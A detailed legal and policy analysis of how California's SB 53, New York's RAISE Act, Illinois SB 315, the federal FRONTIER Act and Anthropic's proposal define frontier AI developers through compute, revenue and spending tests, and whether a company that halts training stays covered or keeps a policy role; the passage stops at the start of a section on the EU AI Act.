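# Who counts as a frontier AI developer, and whether a company that halts training keeps its policy role

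## What a definition of frontier developer can decide

"Frontier AI" is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of companies train such models, and since 2023 governments and industry bodies have written rules for those companies. To be enforceable, each rule needs to define who counts as a frontier developer, but no single definition has been generally adopted. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, on capability together with danger, and on the amount of computation used in training. It also notes that some critics regard the term as hype.

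The definition's wording matters a good deal to a company that decides to halt training, because it can determine whether the company still counts as a frontier developer. If the company no longer counts, it may only be freed from paperwork, or it may also lose some part in making AI policy.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

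The European Union's AI Act regulates "providers", the companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market under their own name. Providers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Sixteen companies made the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, around the time of a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The commitments apply to a company once it signs.

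The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of AI companies, founded in 2023 and funded by its members. For membership purposes, it counts a model as frontier if the model outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

### How large is 10^26?

The operations are arithmetic, such as multiplications and additions. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes more data. The total arithmetic this requires is the model's training compute, which engineers usually count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is a total, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

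Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week if it runs at its top speed of 312 trillion per second. The European threshold of 10^25 operations is about 53,000 times larger, or roughly a thousand A100s running for a year. The Californian threshold would take ten thousand A100s for the same time. Chips run below their rated speed in practice, so a developer would need more of them, though newer chips are also faster. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes this hardware-based estimate and another based on the model's parameters.

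### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but they count training operations because these are much easier to measure. Researchers have found empirical regularities, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability.

Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages of using training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. They conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide where to look, but that compute alone should not determine which safety measures a company must take.

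Compute has problems even as a filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Office has called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", in a working document that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes.

The best-known problem case for training-compute thresholds is a family of OpenAI models from September 2024. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering, so it performed better when given more computation during use. This computation, called inference compute, does not count toward the training total. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below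 the threshold of 10^26 operations that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have set. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes obligations based on inference.

Whether a developer meets a compute threshold also depends on which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for everything after pre-training, and expectations that the share would rise. California's and the EU's laws both count the later stages. Under a cumulative count, a company that stops large new runs but keeps fine-tuning its old models still adds to those models' totals.

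The figures also come from the developers themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

These objections are serious if a threshold is meant to rank models by danger, but less so if it is meant to identify companies. A small, capable model can fall below the threshold while its developer is still covered because of a larger model. The company that built o1-mini was well known, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass whatever threshold lawmakers set today.

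### Defining a model and defining a company

A definition can pick out either a model or the company behind it. American law does both in other industries. Drug regulation applies to the individual drug, while much of banking regulation applies to the bank and varies with its size.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to regulate companies, as banking law does, rather than individual models. Some of the risks they worry about come from how a company operates. It might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems. They also argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so a definition of companies would need less revision. Their sample clause covers anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on research and development of advanced general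 models, or plans to spend that much in the current year.

In comments on a draft report by California's working group on frontier AI, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argued that compute thresholds combined with other measures are, for now, preferable to developer-level thresholds. It conceded that any numerical threshold will go out of date, and concluded that definitions should be easy to revise.

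Compute tests and spending tests are both hard to draft. Ball and Ramakrishnan list a page of awkward questions about what counts as training compute, but a spending test raises its own. For example, if a data centre trains models at night and serves customers by day, how much of its cost is research? A spending test has the advantage that accountants have long experience with such questions.

A law can define frontier developers by both their models and their finances. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, defines a frontier developer as a person who trained one, and then singles out the developers with higher revenue. A company that halts training would still meet the compute threshold, because the number of operations used to train a finished model doesn't change unless someone trains it further. It could fall below a threshold based on spending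 or revenue, since those change every year.

### A duty, a formal role and informal standing

Being a frontier developer under some rule can bring three quite different things, and arguments about halting tend to run them together.

A definition can decide which companies have legal duties. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that regimes govern in similar ways, including through duties like these, but differ in what they govern.

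Another is a formal role: a seat, a membership, a signature, an agreement, or a right to be consulted. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's board consists of representatives of its member companies, so members have a role in overseeing it that outsiders lack.

The last is informal standing, the weight that officials give to a company's views whatever its formal position. No statute grants it, but legal status can bring informal contact with officials. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tell providers to expect informal collaboration with the AI Office's technical staff, though this does not give them a seat on any official body.

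A law can impose duties on a company without giving it a policy role. SB 53 imposes duties on frontier developers but reserves no seat for them on the consortium that will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, once the state provides money for it. The consortium has 14 members: four from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from stakeholder groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four experts in technology and AI. The Secretary of Government Operations might choose an expert who works for a frontier developer, but the company would have no claim to the appointment.

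Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including that of a frontier developer, taking into account input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. For the first review, it collected comments through an online form. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page opened the form to "any interested individual", so frontier developers and members of the public used the same one.

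The distinction between duties and seats matters because a company that sheds a duty is relieved of a burden, while one that loses a seat loses a means of influence. Showing that a halted company would fall outside a definition therefore does not show that it would lose its say. That would also require finding a role that depended on the definition.

### Five questions for each instrument

The instruments differ in so many details that it helps to put the same questions to each.

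1. What does the definition measure: compute, capability, revenue, spending, or presence on the market?
2. Is the test fixed or relative?
3. Does it turn on past acts, present activity or ability?
4. Who decides?
5. How does the status end?

Compute, revenue and spending can be expressed as numbers. To assess capability, someone has to choose tests and interpret the results. Market presence depends on what a company offers to others, regardless of what it may be training privately.

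A fixed threshold tests a model or company against a set number that stays the same as rivals advance, while a relative test compares it with other companies' models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Suppose a company halts after training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. If that growth continued for three years, the largest new runs would use 64 times as much compute. The company's model would still exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26, but it would probably have stopped qualifying under a relative test long before then.

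It is tempting to suppose that compute tests are fixed and capability tests relative, but the pairing is not a necessary one. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations *in 2024*. That is a capability test, and a fixed one, since the performance of 2024 models will not change. (The bill's final version dropped it in favour of a cost floor of $100 million, and Newsom vetoed the bill.)

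An active frontier developer has trained frontier models, is training them now and could train more, so a definition based on any of the three remaining questions will cover it. If the company halts training, it has still trained frontier models in the past, but it is no longer training them, and its ability to train more declines slowly as chips age and staff leave. Some rules have been based on ability. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports from owners of sufficiently powerful computing clusters, whatever they ran on them.

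The wording about time in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause can determine how long a company stays within it after halting research. A company that spends $3 billion on covered research in the first half of 2027 and then stops entirely would stay within the clause through 2028, because the previous year's spending counts, and would leave it on 1 January 2029. If it stopped only its training runs and kept a billion-dollar research programme aimed at new models, it would remain within the clause.

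Whether a company counts as a frontier developer depends partly on who applies the definition and who can change it. A company can count its own training operations, but a regulator or an industry body judges whether its models still match the best, and that judgement may be strict or generous. A company that has halted training could also stop qualifying if the threshold is raised. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of that law let the Attorney General revise the definitions, whereas the final version leaves changes to the Legislature. Changes by statute are slower and harder to challenge in court. In the EU, the Commission itself can amend the compute threshold.

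Finally, a definition may include an exit rule, under which a company or model stops being covered when some condition holds. It may instead apply the test afresh each year, so that the status lapses if the company no longer meets it. If the text is silent, the company and the regulator are left to argue over whether having once trained a frontier model is enough to keep the status permanently. Even a company that keeps the status can have less to do in practice. For example, if it must publish a report before each new release, it has no reports to publish while it releases no models.

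## California's SB 53: a developer defined by what it has trained

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It identifies the companies it covers through four definitions, each of which depends on the one before.

The chain of definitions starts with the foundation model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, so a system built only to steer cars would fall outside the definition, however much computation its developer used.

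A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". In law, a "person" can be a company. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

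Because the count is cumulative, a company can become a frontier developer after it gives up large training runs. Suppose it finishes a model at 8 × 10^25 operations and announces that it will start no more large runs. If it then uses another 3 × 10^25 over the next year on reinforcement learning to improve that model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold.

### Does an abandoned run count?

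Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The definition's phrase "initiated the training of a frontier model" is unclear by itself, because a frontier model is one that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no such model exists when a run begins. The rest of the definition mostly resolves this by adding that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The California Department of Technology repeats those words on its page about the Act.

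Under SB 53, someone is a frontier developer only if they have begun training a frontier model; a plan to train one is not enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the bill dated 11 September 2025, described the term more broadly, as someone who has trained "or plans to train" a frontier model and has access to the necessary compute. That paraphrase would cover a company with a large cluster and a plan to use it, but the statute's wording, which the same analysis sets out some pages earlier, would not.

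Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations but stops at 1.5 × 10^26 because its safety tests give alarming results. The company is a frontier developer because it has already used more than the threshold amount. The half-finished model meets the definition even if the company never releases it.

If the company stops training at 4 × 10^25 operations, whether it counts as a frontier developer depends on when one judges its intention. It intended to pass the threshold when it initiated training, and it can't undo that act. But the statute uses the present tense, "intends", and the company no longer intends to pass the threshold. The present-tense reading seems better, since nearly every duty in the Act concerns a frontier model and this company has none.

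 A company that has only paused at 4 × 10^25, and expects to resume, still intends to cross the threshold and stays covered.

This matters only to a company with no other model above 10^26 operations, because a company that has already finished such a model is a frontier developer regardless of what happens to its later runs.

### Building on another company's model

Lawfare raises the case of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the law counted the operations in the original training, Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer. If the law ignored the original training, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could sell near-frontier products built on other developers' models and stay outside the Act.

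The definition of a frontier developer partly settles this. It requires that *the person* have used, or intend to use, at least 10^26 operations of computing power to train the model. In the example, Alibaba did the original training and Airbnb only the fine-tuning, so the model's total would not by itself make Airbnb a frontier developer. A lawyer could reply that the clause refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, whoever carried it out. But the clause would add very little for finished models if it didn't concern the developer's own use of compute. If it does, a company that stops training and adapts a rival's model gains no new status by doing so, though it keeps whatever status its own earlier models gave it.

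### The revenue test

The revenue test is the only part of the definition that is reapplied each year, based on the previous calendar year's revenue. A frontier developer that earned $900 million in 2026, $400 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028 would be a large frontier developer in 2027, an ordinary one in 2028, and a large one again in 2029.

The test counts all of a company's gross revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, plus the revenue of its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. A laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could therefore stop training, sell nothing and still count as large as long as the chain's revenue was high enough. An independent laboratory has only its own sales to count, but these need not fall when it stops training, because it can keep selling access to its existing models.

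Amendments in early September 2025 raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Business groups were still unhappy with the result, partly because they thought it covered too little. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that small companies can also build risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They quoted a warning from the state's own working group on frontier AI that tests based on a company's size could miss important developers while catching big firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Anthropic, which supported the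 bill, thought the focus on large companies was appropriate because smaller ones were less likely to develop powerful models.

The working group's warning applies less to SB 53 than to a test based only on size. Revenue matters under SB 53 only if a company has trained a frontier model, so a big firm that is only trying AI out isn't covered. A small company that has trained one has fewer duties than a large one, but the law still applies to it.

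### Which duties fall on whom

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

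| Duty | Who owes it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | On releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Include summaries of risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | On the same releases |
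| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Continuously |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Continuously |
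| Run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns | Large frontier developers | Continuously |

Reports to the state go to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute requires summaries of risk assessments only from large frontier developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on the law applies this requirement to all frontier developers. A smaller developer's transparency report need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions.

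The revenue test also determines who can be fined. The civil penalties section applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalties. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section. Its employees could still sue if it punished them for speaking up.

Only the transparency report depends on releasing a model. A large developer that stops training must still keep its framework up to date and send summaries of any assessments of internal use. Even a company that withdraws its models from the public may still have duties, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's storage of a frontier model as well as its use. If thieves copied the stored parameters and someone died as a result, the company would have to report the incident.

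### Is there a way out?

A large frontier developer can stop counting as "large" if its revenue falls, but the Act has no rule for when a company stops being a frontier developer. It sets no number of years after which frontier developer status lapses, provides no procedure for giving it up, and does not address companies that have deleted their models.

Read literally, SB 53 makes frontier developer status permanent, because nothing a company does later can change the fact that it "has trained" a model. The drafters clearly knew how to put a time limit on a test, since they put one on the revenue test. The literal reading also makes practical sense while the company still holds the model, which remains as dangerous as it was when training ended.

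The case for an implied exit from the definition rests on the Act's stated aims. In its findings, the Legislature said it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and might then need additional legislation, which suggests it did not think this Act already covered them. A company that trained one model with more than 10^26 operations in 2025 and then stopped will eventually be behind the frontier.

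The findings are probably not enough to overcome the definition's wording. They explain why the Legislature set a high threshold, but a court would have to add words to the definition to let a company use them to escape coverage. The Act also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, chiefly greater transparency about dangerous models.

The literal reading fits less well when the company no longer has the model. A company that has deleted every copy is still a person who has trained a frontier model, but the duties that concern "its frontier models" no longer apply to anything. The whistleblower rules would still apply, because they cover risks from any foundation model. If the company has instead sold the model, the buyer is not a person who has trained it, so the new owner might owe no duties under the Act unless it qualifies for some other reason.

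Few of these questions are likely to reach a court. The Act has no register of frontier developers, and no agency designates them, so each company decides for itself whether it is one. If a company that had halted training decided it was no longer a frontier developer, the Attorney General could challenge that decision by suing for a penalty, but only if the company was large. A smaller company's status would probably come up only in a dispute with an employee.

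### Who can change the definitions

The September 2025 amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. The Department of Technology now recommends changes, which take effect only if the Legislature enacts them. Lawfare overstates the Department's power by saying it can update the definition itself.

Under the Act, the Department's target is for "frontier developer" to apply to developers who are "themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and for "large frontier developer" to apply to well-resourced ones. The present definition of "frontier developer" is too broad by that standard, because it includes any company that was once at the frontier and has since stopped training.

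The Department must also weigh how early a developer can tell whether a definition will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favor a fixed threshold over a test that compares a developer's models with its rivals'. A company can estimate before a run whether it will pass 10^26 operations, but it can't know whether the result will count as frontier once its rivals have released their own models. The comparison would, however, better identify which developers are at the frontier. According to the committee's analysis, the Department may recommend tests based on capability as well as numerical ones, which leaves both options open.

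The Department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, so far as that is consistent with the Act's purposes. Congress has not yet passed a statute containing such a definition. Tam's *United States*, a survey of American rules on frontier AI, found that several bipartisan proposals had yet to become law.

The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, lists that date and one for each year up to 2039, and shows no report filed for any of them. The Department stopped taking comments for the first round at the end of May.

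On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for stricter AI rules, summarised in his press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing through training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours, according to the CalMatters article *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reported on 2 December that Newsom also planned an executive order to let agencies start preparing for new rules before they pass.

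If the Legislature applied baseline standards to all AI companies, who counts as a frontier developer would matter less for those standards. Either way, a shutdown power would matter to a company that has halted training, because that power concerns the models the company is running.

### No seat to lose

SB 53 gives frontier developers no formal role in making policy. The Department must take input from "industry" in its yearly review, but that word covers a company that trains frontier models, one that has stopped and one that never started.

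The CalCompute consortium also reserves no seats for developers, and it dissolves once it has delivered its report to the Legislature. AI companies appear in this part of the Act mainly as possible contractors, since the report must describe any proposed partnerships or licensing agreements with technology companies.

The closest thing to a privilege that SB 53 gives frontier developers is a choice about how to report incidents, though it gives them no say in what the rules require. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then declare that it will follow the federal version.

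## New York, Illinois and the federal bills: revenue and research spending as tests

Like SB 53, several later American laws and bills start from the computation used in training and then add financial tests. New York and Illinois have enacted laws with the same revenue test as California's. Two federal proposals, a House bill called the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill by Anthropic, also include a research spending test.

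Whether a law's threshold is based on revenue or research spending matters to a company that halts training, because its revenue can continue after the halt, while its research spending falls as soon as it stops paying for training runs.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Compute test | Money test for the stricter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
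| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with the main duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | Trains, or begins to train, a model above 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, not passed | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in development spending, over 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal | Company proposal, with a private draft bill | Develops models above 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue *or* over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

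### New York: a revenue test and a register

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a spending test. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) says that version covered anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the Act's main provisions and removed the spending test.

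The original test would have been very hard to escape because it counted a company's total spending over its lifetime, which can't fall. The revenue test that replaced it covers only the previous calendar year, so a company can drop below the threshold.

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53's definitions almost word for word, including the phrase "has trained, or initiated the training of" and the $500 million threshold, so it leaves the same uncertainty about abandoned training runs.

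Unlike California, New York will have a register of large frontier developers. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Legislature, 2026), the section of the Act that creates the register, bars these companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Each company must file its statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its major owners and its contacts, and must be renewed every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the details change materially. The penalty for failing to file can reach $1,000 a day. The section takes effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027.

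The Act has no rule for leaving the register, but a company's duty to file can end in two ways. If its revenue falls to $500 million or less, it isn't a large frontier developer the following year. If it stops developing, deploying and operating frontier models in New York, it has nothing that requires a statement, however high its revenue. A company that halts training but still serves its old models to New Yorkers must keep filing and paying unless its revenue falls that far.

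The Act is less clear about whether the company stays on the office's public list. The office must publish a list of large frontier developers "who have filed disclosure statements", which, read literally, includes one that filed in 2027 and never renewed. The office can make rules to implement the Act, so it could settle this with a short regulation.

### Illinois: the present tense

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, and as going further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit.

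As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model", where California and New York use "has trained". This small difference could matter to a company that has stopped all training, because it no longer "trains" any model.

This argument is stronger than any the company could make from California's wording, but it probably fails. If the law covered only companies in the middle of a training run, a developer would lose coverage when it finished one run and regain it when it started the next. Its duty to report dangerous incidents would lapse while the public was still using its models. The Act also forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a disclosure statement, and there would be little reason to mention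 operating a model if coverage ended with training. It is more sensible to read "a person who trains" as describing a kind of company, as "a person who builds houses" does. Still, a company's lawyers would point out that the drafters had California's wording available and didn't use it.

A company that has only given up large new runs can't make this argument. If it keeps fine-tuning a model that was already trained with more than 10^26 operations, it is still training a frontier model on any reading.

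Large frontier developers in Illinois must file their first disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 and renew them every year. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's transparency requirements, and the developer publishes the report with appropriate redactions. An audit is required even if the developer hasn't released anything that year, so a halted company that still counted as large would have to keep paying for audits.

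### The FRONTIER Act: revenue and spending together

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with original cosponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's compute threshold and its phrase "has trained, or initiated the training of", and applies them to entities in interstate or foreign commerce. It sorts the developers that qualify into tiers.

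- A **large frontier developer** had, over the preceding 36 months and together with its affiliates, more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
- A **very large frontier developer** had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

The company must meet both conditions to enter a tier, and it repeats the calculation on the first day of every month. Development spending covers the training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation of models.

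In the large tier, whether a company qualifies depends mostly on its spending and very little on its revenue. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, which any company spending $1 billion on AI is likely to earn if it sells anything. The sponsors intended spending to matter more. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argued that tying coverage to substantial research investment would spare smaller companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

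Each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, commission an annual audit and register each year. Very large developers must hire a licensed verification organisation, which assesses whether their safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months. Unlike SB 53, the bill would let the government fine even the smallest frontier developers, by up to $1 million per violation per day.

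As in California, the lowest tier has no expiry date. However, the bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise (but not lower) the compute and money thresholds by regulation, with a review at least every two years. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, a company that had halted after training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer be a frontier developer, though it could not make that change itself.

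The bill counts a foundation model only if it is "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company that had taken its only frontier model offline, and no longer used it internally, could also argue that the model had stopped qualifying. The government could reply that the phrase covers past use.

### Anthropic's either/or test

Anthropic (2026) set out its own test in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. A covered developer would have to meet two criteria:

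1. It develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, *or* spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute figure is a tenth of the one in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, so the financial test must exclude more companies. Counting only AI revenue also avoids treating a small laboratory as large because a supermarket chain owns it, as California does. Anthropic added that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

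Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic had since turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. The draft would require safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk. The draft is private and may change. The law firm takes the either/or test from the June framework, so the draft bill's own definition could differ.

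### One company under each test

Suppose a company has $3 billion a year in revenue from selling access to its models and spends $6 billion a year on research. At the end of 2027 it stops all training. Its customers stay, so its revenue in 2028 is still $3 billion, but its research spending drops to $300 million, nearly all of it on securing and testing the models it still sells.

On its 2028 figures, the company easily passes a $500 million revenue test but fails a $1 billion spending test. A rule that required both would no longer cover it. Anthropic's rule requires only one, so the company would meet the second criterion until its AI revenue fell to $500 million or less too. It could still dispute the first criterion, which is in the present tense, by saying that it no longer develops models. New York would also continue to treat the company as large, because its test uses only revenue.

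The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both tests, but it counts revenue and research spending over a 36-month window, so a company that halts training leaves the tiers slowly. When training stops, the window holds $9 billion of revenue and $18 billion of spending, which puts the company in the very large tier. Each month after that, $500 million of spending drops out of the window and $25 million enters. On 1 June 2029 the spending total is about $9.9 billion, and the company leaves the very large tier. On 1 January 2031, exactly three years after the halt, the total is $900 million, and the company leaves the large tier but is still a frontier developer.

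Whether the company stays in the large tier depends on how much it continues to spend on security and evaluation. One billion dollars over 36 months is about $333 million a year. If the company spent $350 million a year on this work instead of $300 million, it would stay in the large tier for as long as it kept that up. A company that halts training out of concern for safety is the kind that might spend this much, and it would then remain subject to the bill's audits.

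How much research spending falls also depends on the kind of halt. If a company ends its large training runs and moves the money into experiments on smaller models, its spending may not fall at all.

The tests also give different results for a laboratory that trains a frontier model before it has anything to sell. If it spends $4 billion a year and earns nothing, California and New York treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, exempt from the heavier duties. Anthropic's rule would cover it because of its spending. The FRONTIER Act would leave it out of both upper tiers because it lacks $50 million in revenue, unless an affiliate's revenue met that threshold.

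### No advisory seats

These provisions give a covered developer little formal role to lose. In New York, the office that keeps the register must recommend updates to the Act every year from 2028, and the Act gives developers no right to be consulted. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency makes similar recommendations from 2029, in consultation with the Attorney General.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary make rules through the ordinary notice-and-comment process, which is open to anyone. It provides for expert panels to advise on licensing the verification organisations, but reserves no places on them for developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no advisory seat either. It describes a right to an expedited hearing for a developer that the Commerce Secretary has ordered to suspend a model. A company that had halted training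 could use that right to defend a model it was still running, but the hearing would concern the order, not policy.

Anthropic needed no seat to put its draft in front of Congress. It relied on its informal standing.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and also to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 18 November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

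The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but think divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

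One of Trahan's changes, to which state laws the bill would override, would matter to a halted company with strong sales. The July version would override closely related state laws, and its sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Under that version, the company in the example would face only the federal tiers and would leave the last of the upper ones in 2031. The reworked version would override only less strict state laws, so the company could leave the federal tiers and still owe New York a disclosure statement for as long as its revenue stayed above $500 million and it ran its models there.

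## The EU AI Act: a provider defined by the models it has on the market

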